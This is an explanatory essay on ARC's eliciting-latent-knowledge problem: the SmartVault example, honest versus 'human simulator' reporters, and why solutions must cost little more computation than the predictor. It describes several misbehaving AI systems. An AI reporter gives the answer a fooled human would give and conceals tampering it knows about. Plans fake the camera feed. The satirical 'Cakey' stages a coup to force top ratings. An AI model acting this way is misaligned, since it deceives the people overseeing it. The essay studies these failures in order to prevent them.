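# Computational cost limits on solutions to eliciting latent knowledge

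## The predictor, the reporter and two ways of answering a question

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. "Latent" means hidden from the person who asks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser scans to an operator. Both have the same data, but the operator cannot make sense of the cloud of laser points, while the drone's model can infer from it the shape and distance of nearby objects. This information is therefore latent for the operator.

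ARC accepts only solutions that need little more computation than the model whose knowledge they elicit. The basic difficulty arises even without this limit, and ARC explains it using an imaginary building.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault guards a diamond. It has a camera, many sensors and a lot of machinery that, used in the right combination, can stop even a sophisticated thief. The owner can watch the camera feed but does not know how to work the machinery, so an AI operates it.

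The core of the AI is a trained model called the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate some of the forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and executes the one with the best predicted rating.

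Nothing in this loop checks the diamond itself. A plan that keeps the thief out scores well, but so does one that lets the thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so reading them does not help. If faking a safe diamond is easier than keeping one safe, a search for videos that look good will tend to find fakes, even without any hostile intent.

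The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, since a capable enough system might defeat every sensor, leaving people in a permanent race against their own security system. They would prefer to question the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with it. The predictor's calculations must then take the tampering into account, because the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and works from clear cases, in which a model correctly forecasts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event didn't happen.

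The reporter is an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers when a weak AI runs the vault so clumsily that anyone watching can tell what happened, but not in the cases that matter most. The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on the easy cases and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones.

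ARC's researchers confine the problem to questions that have a clear answer, even if no human could ever find it out. When readers commenting on the report's announcement questioned whether the question about the diamond has an answer in such cases, the researchers replied that it is easy to construct toy worlds in which the diamond has plainly left the room although nothing a human could do would reveal it. If someone replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it would be debatable whether the original was still there, and ARC does not ask a reporter to settle that.

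### Two Bayes nets

To say what an honest reporter would compute, one needs some account of how the predictor thinks. ARC assumes a simple one, a Bayes net. This is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its possible values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. The probability of a complete state of the world is the product of the entries:

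P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

A node can be as coarse as "Is the diamond in the room?" or as fine as the voltage on one wire.

Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the rest. Predicting effects from causes is easy, because one can draw values for the nodes at the top and then for the nodes below them. It can be extremely hard to infer the causes of an observed effect, because this may require comparing many combinations of hidden causes that could explain it.

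The predictor takes the first part of the video and the action sequence as given, infers everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. ARC also uses a Bayes net to model the human who labels the training data. The human sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers what happened, and answers questions based on that.

The two nets need not share any nodes except those for the observations and the actions. In ARC's example, the human's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. ARC calls this kind of difference an ontology mismatch.

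### One robbery, two answers

Suppose that under one plan, a thief covers the camera lens with a screen showing the diamond on its pedestal, then walks out with the real diamond. No viewer could spot the screen. Someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault.

After inference, the predictor's nodes assign high probability to a screen being in front of the lens and to the diamond's coordinates being inside a moving bag. They therefore also assign high probability to the video showing a diamond at rest.

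The direct translator is the honest reporter. It goes through the predictor's position nodes until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and sets the human's node to "inside a robber's pack". It then answers "no", as a human with that belief would, and never uses the forecast video.

The human simulator takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor. It enters these in the human's Bayes net and infers the rest as the human would. Suppose the human's net gives a flawless screen a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and an undisturbed diamond 999 in 1,000. Both would produce exactly this video, so by Bayes' rule the video doesn't change the odds. The human simulator assigns a 99.9% probability to the diamond being there, so it answers yes.

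Christiano had written both procedures as formulas in an earlier essay, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here q is the question and ω is the observations, for instance a video. P is the human's probability distribution over possible histories s, and O(s) is what the sensors would record in history s. The primed symbols are the AI's counterparts. Answer turns a set of beliefs in human terms into a sentence, and c maps the AI's histories to the human's. HumanAnswer does the inference in the human's model, while IntendedAnswer does it in the AI's model and then uses c to translate the result into the human's. In Christiano's test case, the AI's model distinguishes a real cat in a room from a hacked camera that shows a cat. The map c preserves this distinction.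 Going from the AI's history to the observations, and from there to the human's history, gives "real cat" in both cases because the two situations produce the same video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
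| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | Diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay written for readers of ARC's report, points out that a human simulator need not aim to please or deceive anyone. The name can wrongly suggest such an aim. The reporter works out the answer much as a person would, even though it could have looked the answer up in the predictor. On this reading, it fails on hard questions because its reasoning is not good enough, and better motives would not help.

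### Why the labels do not settle it

Training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers depart from the labels. The labels come from people who watched the videos. Those people would have got cases like the bottom row of the table wrong, so the training data cannot include such cases with correct labels. The two reporters agree on everything else, so their loss is identical, and the data do not steer gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network step by step, toward one rather than the other. Christiano had described the same problem in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, noting that predicting human answers is especially natural to learn for an AI whose task already involves predicting humans.

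Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, because the human simulator is rewarded for reproducing a systematic mistake, while the direct translator loses reward for giving the true answer. Friedl and colleagues have turned both observations into theorems. Under their assumptions, when the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all shifts in its environment will simulate the evaluator. When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. The second theorem shows that this risk exists but does not estimate its size. Its proof assumes that the human and the AI use the same set of variables, so the ambiguity exists even without an ontology mismatch.

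ARC sets labelling mistakes aside. Christiano and colleagues see several ways to make them rare or harmless, although some researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have treated them as the main obstacle. One way is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. Another is to reduce the amount of data the reporter needs, since a reporter that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues consider the tie between the two ways of answering to be the fundamental problem, because it would remain even if every label were correct.

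### Best-effort inference

ARC considers taking the labels from someone who knows more than a viewer does, a trusted operator who runs the vault's machinery under orders to fool other people. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on flaw 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that answers as the observer would now gets the question wrong.

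*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It trains an honest persona on data written by a model that has seen whether a biased or an unbiased hidden prompt produced each response. A reviewer who saw only the response would not know which prompt was used. The paper's reason is that if such a reviewer could have written the data, simulating the reviewer would be the easiest thing to learn.

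A better human simulator could still match the operator's labels, though. It keeps the human's Bayes net but reasons in it more thoroughly than any human, so it checks all hundred flaws and finds number 9. Perfect inference would certainly find it too, but is infeasible. For example, recovering the text of an encrypted message would take an impossibly long computation. ARC therefore assumes best-effort inference, which gets as close to the right probabilities as the available computation allows.

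ARC argues that a reporter doing its best in the human's net can match the operator. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the tampered camera will show nothing odd, it must have identified the flaw that the operator used, and the reporter would then identify it too. If the predictor misses the flaw, the direct translator has nothing to translate and also gets the question wrong. Either way, honest reporting has no advantage on any training question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the argument could fail, because someone might devise questions on which inference in the human's net is much harder than translation.

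More thought cannot supply a concept that the human's net lacks. ARC imagines an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory, under conditions that look innocent to people and through physics that no human understands. The predictor has learned this physics and foresees the tampering. The direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator does not, however long it thinks. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, makes the human's net as strong as possible by letting AI assistants first teach the human new science, within the limit on computation. It still supposes that the net lacks some of what the predictor has learned.

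### Breaking the tie with a penalty

Since the answers do not distinguish the two reporters, ARC turns to how each reporter produces them. It adds a penalty, which machine-learning researchers call a regularizer, to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + weight × penalty

The penalty measures some internal feature of the reporter, such as its size or running time. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, the first term is the same for both, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. When some labels are wrong, the direct translator does worse on the first term because it doesn't copy human mistakes, and its advantage on the penalty has to exceed that loss. This is why ARC expects a good penalty to provide some tolerance for bad data.

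Adding a penalty also technically avoids the impossibility theorem, which covers only methods that treat equally capable agents alike. The harder task is to ensure that the penalty is lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator, which ARC wants to hold for every plausible predictor.

### Proposal and counterexample

ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, a way the predictor and the human might think, and the builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. The builder can argue that this story is implausible or inconsistent, but if that fails, the builder needs a new strategy. One proposal was to train on easy questions, and the bad reporter in its counterexample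 was the human simulator. The next was to use labels from the operator, and the bad reporter there was one that does best-effort inference.

For a counterexample to count, the model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and it must in the relevant sense know better. The case does not have to be likely, because under the worst-case standard a strategy fails if any plausible predictor defeats it. Christiano and colleagues adopt this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could stop working soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and no time to find another. The standard also speeds up research, since it is easier to describe one way a strategy could fail than to explain fully how real networks behave.

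Requiring a failure story to be "plausible" does rule some out. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a story about an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. This turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then replaced the atoms with a model that was merely lower-level or stranger than the human one, and the difficulty came back. Bayes nets are a similar simplification. ARC expects real predictors to be much messier, but doubts that the messiness would make a method work if it fails on tidy reasoning.

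In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, alignment researcher Abram Demski warns against treating a breaker's story as a forecast. The human simulator example shows that human feedback cannot rule out a certain kind of reporter, but not how often training would produce one. A commenter on the essay objected to the game itself, arguing that researchers who treat each speculative danger as settled limit themselves to a small, contorted set of solutions and discard simple methods that experiments might have shown to work. Demski replied that the builder can present such evidence, and that the game can also be played with probabilities instead of worst cases.

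That reply is fair to the game as Demski describes it, but ARC's version does not take probabilities into account. A method that ARC has rejected may therefore still work on most of the predictors people train, and only experiments can show how many it works on.

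## Why the reporter must cost little more than the predictor

Christiano and colleagues at ARC want a reporter that a developer could add to a commercial system without falling behind rivals who add none. A method that would eventually produce honest answers must therefore also be "competitive" to count as a solution, which means it uses only a little more computation than training the unaligned benchmark. This benchmark is the model that the developer would train if nobody cared about honesty.

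The benchmark is whatever works best, however odd. In an example that Christiano and colleagues call silly, the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to score it on how delicious its cakes are. The benchmark is then an AI named Cakey, which stages a coup once it is clever enough and forces people to give all its cakes ten out of ten. A safer AI has to match Cakey's baking, because otherwise people still have a reason to train Cakey.

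### Three budgets

An appendix to ARC's report sets out the problem. A developer starts with an architecture M, which is a network with adjustable parameters, and a loss function ℒ, which might measure errors in predicting video or how people label images. Training M to lower this loss produces the benchmark.

To solve ELK for this benchmark, a researcher has to supply a modified architecture, M⁺, and a procedure for training it. M⁺ takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs, and afterwards it can answer a question in natural language. Three conditions limit the cost:

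- computation to train M⁺ ≈ computation to train M
- time to run M⁺ ≈ time to run M
- ℒ(M⁺) ≈ ℒ(M), when nobody asks a question

The remaining condition is honesty. M⁺ must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The training budget covers the whole procedure. The researcher may train M⁺ from scratch on a modified loss, or train the benchmark first and then fine-tune it to answer questions. If AI assistants help people understand the vault well enough to label the data, their computation also counts toward the budget. Without this budget, people could study a predictor for as long as they liked before training a reporter for it, which would allow the brute-force methods ARC wants to exclude.

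A developer trains a model once but may run it billions of times, so running time needs its own limit. Otherwise a reporter that took little compute to train could do an enormous calculation for every answer.

The limit on loss closes a different loophole, making a model honest by making it ignorant. A developer could train the predictor to forecast what a person would forecast instead of what the camera will show. Such a model would have little hidden knowledge to report and might take little compute to train and run, but it would miss whatever people miss. The limit applies only when nobody asks a question, because the benchmark cannot answer questions and so has no loss to compare when one is asked.

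Worse performance can be converted into an equivalent amount of extra computation. If M⁺ forecasts only as well as a benchmark trained with half the computation, its developer has in effect used twice the computation needed for that performance, even if the method added nothing to the computation used in training. A method can therefore seem to need little extra computation because it makes the forecasts worse instead.

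ARC gives no percentage for any of these conditions and asks only for "similar" figures. Still, the limit leaves much more room for changing the reporter than for changing the predictor. If training a reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, the total is 1.1 times the benchmark, and doubling the reporter's compute raises it to only 1.2 times. Forcing the predictor to reason in human concepts could increase the predictor's compute, which is by far the larger part of the total, and could also worsen its forecasts. In practice, the limit mostly requires leaving the predictor as it would have been anyway.

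Training will not necessarily select an honest reporter that meets all three budgets, because a human simulator may also meet them while using fewer resources.

### Small overheads and shrinking ones

A footnote to ARC's definition adds that the extra cost should ideally grow "sublinearly", or more slowly than the cost of the benchmark. Christiano gave a fuller version of this standard in an earlier essay, *Desiderata for AI alignment*, where he counted an alignment strategy as a success if the fraction of resources spent on alignment research and running overhead fell toward zero as AI systems became more powerful.

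A small overhead is different from a shrinking one. The table shows four ways the extra cost of training an honest model might change as the cost of the benchmark grows from $1 million to $1 billion.

| How the extra cost behaves | Extra cost for a $1 million benchmark | Extra cost for a $1 billion benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $1 million | $1 million (100%) | $1 million (0.1%) |
| Always 1% of the benchmark | $10,000 (1%) | $10 million (1%) |
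| Always 100 times the benchmark | $100 million (10,000%) | $100 billion (10,000%) |
| Starts at 1% and grows with the square of the benchmark's cost | $10,000 (1%) | $10 billion (1,000%) |

The fixed overhead doubles the compute at first but becomes negligible as the model grows, so it satisfies the footnote. A constant 1% overhead does not, strictly speaking, although few developers would object to it. The overhead in the last row is the most worrying, because on a small model nobody could distinguish it from a constant 1%, yet at full scale the honest model needs eleven times as much compute as the benchmark.

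This is why a theoretical argument is not enough. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that even with a proof that training an aligned model is harder only by some bounded amount, it would still matter greatly whether the aligned model was 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. Researchers would have to measure the overhead and how it scales. Those two figures are the totals for the 1% and hundredfold overheads in the table.

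One can also express the difference as a delay. Assume that two developers have equal budgets, that budgets double every year, and that a model's ability depends only on how much computation went into training the predictor. If one developer trains for honesty and this multiplies its total cost by k, it will match the other's current model after log₂ k years. For k = 1.01 this is about five days, for k = 2 it is a year, and for k = 101 it is about six years and eight months. Real progress is less regular, but the calculation shows roughly how far each overhead would put a developer behind its competitors.

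### Competition

Christiano had been using benchmarks for some time before ARC posed ELK, and one of them, in *My research methodology*, works the same way as the SmartVault. He starts from such a benchmark and rejects any proposed replacement if he can tell a plausible story in which it is badly misaligned or uncompetitive. A safe method that needs too much computation therefore fails, just as a dangerous one does.

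The reporter should need little more computation than the predictor because avoiding dangerous AI is trivial if it doesn't matter how much one gives up. *Desiderata for AI alignment* points out that one could build a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much one has to give up. Ideally, according to the essay, alignment would require little extra computation or data and no extra engineering for each new application, and it would not restrict the techniques that developers can use.

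Christiano's main argument is that if safety makes AI systems much less efficient, the most powerful and efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. A cautious developer cannot prevent this alone, because its restraint does not stop anyone else. Likewise, a country that holds back its AI industry for safety may be overtaken by one that does not.

The SmartVault's owner could refuse to run any plan that people cannot follow, and would then never need a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may be a very effective way to use powerful AI. If so, someone will have a strong incentive to do it and may deploy such a system despite everyone else's best efforts. They want to remove the economic incentive to take that risk, even in a pessimistic world where AI systems quickly build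 very useful models of reality that no human understands. A reporter that needed little extra computation would remove it, because the owner could still choose plans by their predicted results and find out which ones only appeared to work.

### Growth

ARC's worst-case standard is motivated by the fear that a method may stop working as models improve, and this fear also bears on how much compute a method needs. *Desiderata for AI alignment* gives the example of an agent trained on a reward that only roughly matches what people want. The agent is likely to fail once it is sophisticated enough, unless the reward becomes more sophisticated too.

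Researchers could keep repairing such a method, but the repairs would add to the resources it requires. If AI takes over much of AI research, the models could change very quickly, and developers would have to choose between waiting for the next repair and going ahead without it. Christiano accepts that this would be tolerable if the repairs stayed modest compared with the investment in capabilities. But he objects that nobody can say in advance whether they will, and that people find it easy to be optimistic that they will.

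He makes a similar point about overhead in general, that it is fairly easy to tell whether a proposal is plausibly competitive but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. A proposal that forbids some useful training technique is clearly at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how useful the technique would have become. This argument does not depend on markets or rival countries, because even a world government with a single AI project would need to know how much overhead safety would add. A strict limit keeps researchers from assuming that the overhead will be acceptable.

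### Could society pay much more?

The argument from competition assumes that developers will not, or cannot, agree to bear the cost together. Researchers often call this cost the alignment tax. According to *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. The first is to reduce the tax by finding more efficient methods or favoring AI algorithms that are easier to align. The second is to get people to accept it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. ARC's cost limit is entirely part of the first approach.

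If governments required every developer to use an honest reporter that made each model need 101 times as much compute, no law-abiding developer would fall behind another. The world would get powerful AI later, which some people would consider an advantage. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* points out that humanity could avoid an AI takeover by never building superintelligent AI, or by building it and keeping it locked in a box, so survival doesn't require matching the most capable system that anyone could train. But Carlsmith also wants to gain access to the benefits of superintelligent AI, and a very large overhead could put many of those benefits out of reach.

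High stakes could justify checks that take a lot of compute, even without a law requiring them. Suppose the SmartVault's search evaluates 10,000 candidate plans, with one predictor run each, and one honest answer takes as much compute as 100 runs. Asking for an honest answer only about the winning plan would add 1% to the compute used by the search. For an irreversible decision, such as whether to let an AI take control of a power grid, an operator might gladly accept a far larger increase.

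The search favors fakes, plans that look like they protect the diamond but don't. If only 1 in 100 of the top-rated plans really protects it, the owner will have to check about 100 plans to find one. Those checks take as much compute as 10,000 predictor runs, which doubles the total. Selective checking also doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, because the reporter must be trained before it can answer any questions. It is most promising for methods that take little compute to train but are slow to answer, when fakes are rare and there is time to wait.

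Developers are unlikely to recover the extra cost of an honest reporter by charging more for it. A customer who asks about the diamond and hears that it is safe cannot tell a direct translator from a human simulator, and has no reason to pay more for the direct translator until the diamond turns out to be missing. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, an essay by a company with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that alignment research is likely to help developers stay ahead of their competitors rather than slow them down. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for ELK.

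### Could weaker models be enough?

Developers could also get around the limit by training only weaker AIs, using methods that break a task into pieces small enough for people to check. Those AIs would then help the world reach a more stable position, for example by solving alignment themselves. Christiano and colleagues describe this as one of two hopes held by people who expect alignment to go well in practice. The other is that ELK will turn out to be easy. If the weaker AIs succeed, the compute a reporter needs would have to stay practical only for the models that do this work.

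The idea has gained support since ARC's report. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds on his argument that people should try extremely hard to use AI labor to make civilization better at handling the alignment problem. He considers automated alignment research an especially important case and examines how it could fail.

A study Anthropic published in August 2026 adds some experimental evidence. AI agents acting as automated researchers devised training to reduce ten alignment failures in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with attempts to get around safety rules. The agents improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks while preserving their capabilities. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, and it remained effective in a separate audit based on longer conversations and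 on a model 4.5 times larger.

This is good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research with little loss of capability. But the agents were working on failures that benchmarks can detect. In ELK, the failures that matter are false answers that no human can detect, so an automated researcher that had accidentally trained a human simulator would still get excellent scores. A 4.5-fold increase in size is also much smaller than the thousandfold growth in the table above.

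In an online discussion involving Carlsmith, one participant observed that if there is an alignment tax, it also applies to the AIs doing alignment research. This matters if they are in a race with AIs that make models more capable and are not subject to the tax. If honesty required a lot of extra computation, that overhead would slow down the research meant to reduce it.

### ARC's reply

ARC does not claim that these alternatives must fail. Christiano and colleagues see a worst-case solution as a way to stop relying on hope, and they think it would make survival significantly more likely if AI progress is fast or humanity's response is uncoordinated. They also say that nobody they have spoken to would be content to leave ELK unsolved forever if it proved to be a real problem. If it were left unsolved, people might watch AIs build a complicated factory in Tanzania without being able to tell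 whether it was making drones to kill them. The dispute is therefore about when a solution with little computational overhead becomes necessary and who should look for it.

On the second question, they argue for starting now even if AIs will do most of the work later. Early research would show whether the problem can be handed over to AIs. It would also help people provide the close oversight that AIs doing the research will need, and their abilities may be uneven.

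In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano writes that society will be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency to align AI reliably, but that coordination becomes harder as the loss grows. Enforcing safety rules is already difficult within one country and harder between countries.

If following the rules costs 101 times as much as the benchmark, a developer who breaks them can match a law-abiding competitor's predictor with about 1% of the competitor's budget. Regulators would then have to find every offender with at least that much to spend. If following the rules costs only 1.01 times as much, an offender needs about 99% of the competitor's budget, so few developers could offend, and they would gain little.

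Christiano also responds to the objection that the standard may be impossible to meet. He thinks it is very hard to say in advance what is possible, and he had found no fundamental obstruction when he wrote the essay. If there is one, he would like to understand it in detail, because knowing how far alignment methods must fall short would help people build institutions to cope with the shortfall. The goals might also turn out to be "almost possible", in which case researchers would need to weaken them only slightly.

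These replies give good reasons to aim for a very low overhead, but they do not show that a method with a higher overhead is useless. On the assumptions used above, a developer with a one-year lead could double its costs and remain level with its nearest rival, and an international agreement might make a larger increase feasible. For overheads between 1% and a hundredfold, a method's value depends on politics, on how far ahead the careful developers are, and on how quickly the overhead grows. ARC's test does not distinguish between methods in that range because it classifies proposals only as competitive or not.

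The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has more recently used looser language. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of an agenda that has since moved away from training reporters, describes the goal as aligned systems with a "manageable" alignment tax. Part of the agenda is to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analyzing its internal workings. ARC holds this estimate to a different standard, requiring it to be at least as efficient as one obtained by running the model on random inputs and counting the results.

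## Brute-force methods that the cost limit rules out

Without limits on training computation, running time or lost performance, people could try brute-force translation, which means recovering a predictor's knowledge by a procedure that takes far more resources than training or running the predictor. AI systems could teach people all the science that the predictor has learned, or a research team could study its network until they understood it. Christiano and colleagues consider both routes, along with a search for the best model of the world that people could adopt. That search is meant to stay within those limits but has a different problem.

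### Teaching people what the predictor knows

In the SmartVault's hardest case, an attack relies on physics that no human knows, so an obvious remedy is to learn it. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything people do to understand the world better, from reading books and weighing arguments to running experiments. In the Bayes net model, these activities change the human's net. Ordinary science may be too slow to keep up with an AI that learns quickly, so the proposal is to have AI assistants automate it.

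The assistants might themselves mislead people. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are proposals for preventing this by training assistants only on tasks that break down into pieces a person can check. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that this works, and that the assistants report their findings as honestly and fully as their abilities and resources allow.

A person with such assistants then operates the vault, devises attacks that nobody could have thought of without help, and labels the results. A reporter that reasons in the original human net gets some of these labels wrong, no matter how thoroughly it reasons. If the assistants taught people everything the predictor knows, people could understand every attack the predictor could foresee.

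The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the forecasts, whereas scientists change their beliefs for reasons that other people can follow. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort, and either might take less for a given kind of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They find it very plausible that training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does would take significantly more computation than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. They can imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks, and people know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

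Suppose that assistants able to teach everything would need fifty times as much computation as the predictor. The budget covers only a small part of that, so the assistants stop before they have taught everything. The bad reporter that survives does best-effort inference in the best human-understandable net that the assistants could build within the budget. As far as anyone can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it fails when an attack depends on something the assistants never taught.

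Learning only some of the physics also helps less than it seems. Once people can recognize fakes that use the physics they have learned, they will rate those fakes poorly, and the vault's search will find fakes that use physics they haven't learned.

ARC's argument shows that a large gap between gradient descent and science is possible, but does not measure it. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine the counterexample. They also describe a case in which science might do better. If the AI understood the world as vibrating strings and people understood it as particles, scientists could trace how the strings give rise to the particles.

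They worry more about messy knowledge, such as rules of thumb entangled with beliefs, or a mass of useful correlations with no hierarchy. It is an empirical question how much of a real predictor's knowledge is like this. In its contest announcement, ARC says it expects people could understand the missing facts given enough time or AI assistance, but not within the available budget.

### Searching for the best model people could adopt

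If gradient descent is an efficient way to learn, people might use it to choose their own beliefs. This is the idea behind Christiano's imitative generalization scheme, which Beth Barnes explains in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* using photographs of dogs.

In the labelled photos, every husky is standing on snow. In the photos that people want to classify, some huskies are on grass. A network trained in the usual way may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", because this rule fits the labels as well as a description of the dog does. A person would find the rule absurd, so imitative generalization uses human judgment to choose between rules. It searches for the written instructions, z, with the highest score:

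score(z) = log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

P_H(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following the instructions would give to the correct label y for photo x. The sum runs over all the labelled photos. People cannot judge every candidate set of instructions, so two models learn to imitate their judgments, and the search uses those models. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to classify the new photos, and a final model learns to imitate their answers. Each model only has to imitate people on the kind of question it was trained on, and the step from snow to grass relies on human reasoning.

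The score has the same form as a Bayesian update. If an ideal Bayesian reasoner supplied the judgments, and z could represent any set of beliefs, the best-scoring z would represent that reasoner's beliefs after seeing all the labelled photos.

In the SmartVault example, z is a change to the human's Bayes net, x is the first part of a video and the actions, and y is what the camera shows next. Christiano and colleagues imagine giving the search as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark would take. People would then use the improved net to operate the vault and label what happened. Unlike AI-assisted science, the search could find a net that nobody would have reached by a series of understandable steps.

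It is already doubtful that this would fit the budget. Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, mainly because nobody knows what form z should take. If z is text, the search has no gradient to follow, and the text may have to be extremely long. For example, a blind person with only written instructions for recognizing a husky would have to calculate the edges in the picture pixel by pixel. People are good at vision, but it is much less clear how to help them use instructions about protein folding.

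Another option is for z to be a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People can then leave the low-level steps to the network and judge whether the notes fit its structure. If the "snow detector" can set off the "husky detector" without any input from the ears, tail or coat, the notes are probably wrong. But it is unclear what notes would give people access to everything the network had learned. A long text would also take too long for a person to read, so a trustworthy AI would have to find the relevant parts, which requires more computation.

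Even assuming that researchers can overcome all of this, ARC finds a counterexample. People hope that the search will add a better theory of transistors to their net and leave the "diamond" and "robber" nodes unchanged. But the net that predicts best may not have those nodes. It may also keep a node called "diamond" but change its meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. In either case, people can use the net to predict what the camera will show but not to tell whether the diamond is there.

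The first term of the score offers some protection, because people will find a very strange net implausible. However, P_H(z) counts only once, while the sum grows with every video. Suppose a strange net scores 10,000 points lower than the best familiar one for plausibility, but 0.01 points higher on each video. With more than a million videos, the strange net has the higher total score.

The developer could give plausibility more weight, but the resulting net would forecast less well than the benchmark, so the limit on lost performance would rule it out. If people go back to labelling with a net they understand, the bad reporter that survives is again the one that does best-effort inference in that net.

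### Studying the network for years

Even if people could never have found the predictor's net by doing science, they can examine how it works once it is trained. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens simulating our universe and giving us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the output into a video of our lives. Civilization might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the underlying rules, but people who could watch the simulation run might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to familiar things. Once they found the right correspondence, it might be obviously correct.

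If developers' budgets double every year, as in the earlier calculation of delays, even a three-year study sets a developer back as much as an eightfold overhead would. The next predictor may also represent the world differently and need another study.

If the team has to stop after a few weeks, it may have several possible correspondences and no good way to choose between them. One might pick out the part of the network that tracks whether a viewer would think the diamond is there, instead of the part that tracks the diamond. The two parts agree whenever the video isn't misleading, but a reporter based on the first would be a human simulator.

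When a single neuron represents a concept, researchers may be able to rule out an incorrect correspondence by looking at how the neuron relates to others. In the hard cases, a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internal state, and specifying that function may take more information than specifying the predictor. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter can then easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for. The researchers' sense that their interpretation fits would be good evidence only if incorrect correspondences seldom produced the same sense.

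### Defining the right answer without running the procedure

ARC wants to describe exactly how a team could recognize the right correspondence for any net. It does not expect anyone to have time to run the procedure, but the procedure may still be useful as a definition of the right answer.

Testing whether a number is prime is a familiar example. A whole number greater than 1 is prime if no whole number other than 1 and itself divides it. Checking every possible divisor of a 300-digit number would take far longer than the age of the universe, but a computer can determine in seconds whether the number is prime by using tests that don't search for divisors. The slow procedure defines the correct answer, and mathematicians can prove that a fast test agrees with it.

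For ELK, the slow procedure might be a team of people, or many AI assistants breaking the work into checkable pieces, who examine a proposed correspondence for as long as necessary. They would check whether their interpretations of different parts of the network were consistent and judge which interpretation was least likely to have invented the concepts they were looking for. If researchers could fully define these checks, they could try to find a loss function that favored the same correspondence but required much less computation. Christiano and colleagues think a full definition would be a plausible solution to ELK, because it could serve as either a training loss or a recipe for automated interpretability.

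They did not have such a definition, and having one would not guarantee that an equivalent requiring little computation exists. But the cost limit applies only to computation that a developer performs, so a method that needs far too much computation for training could still help researchers work out what a practical method should aim for.

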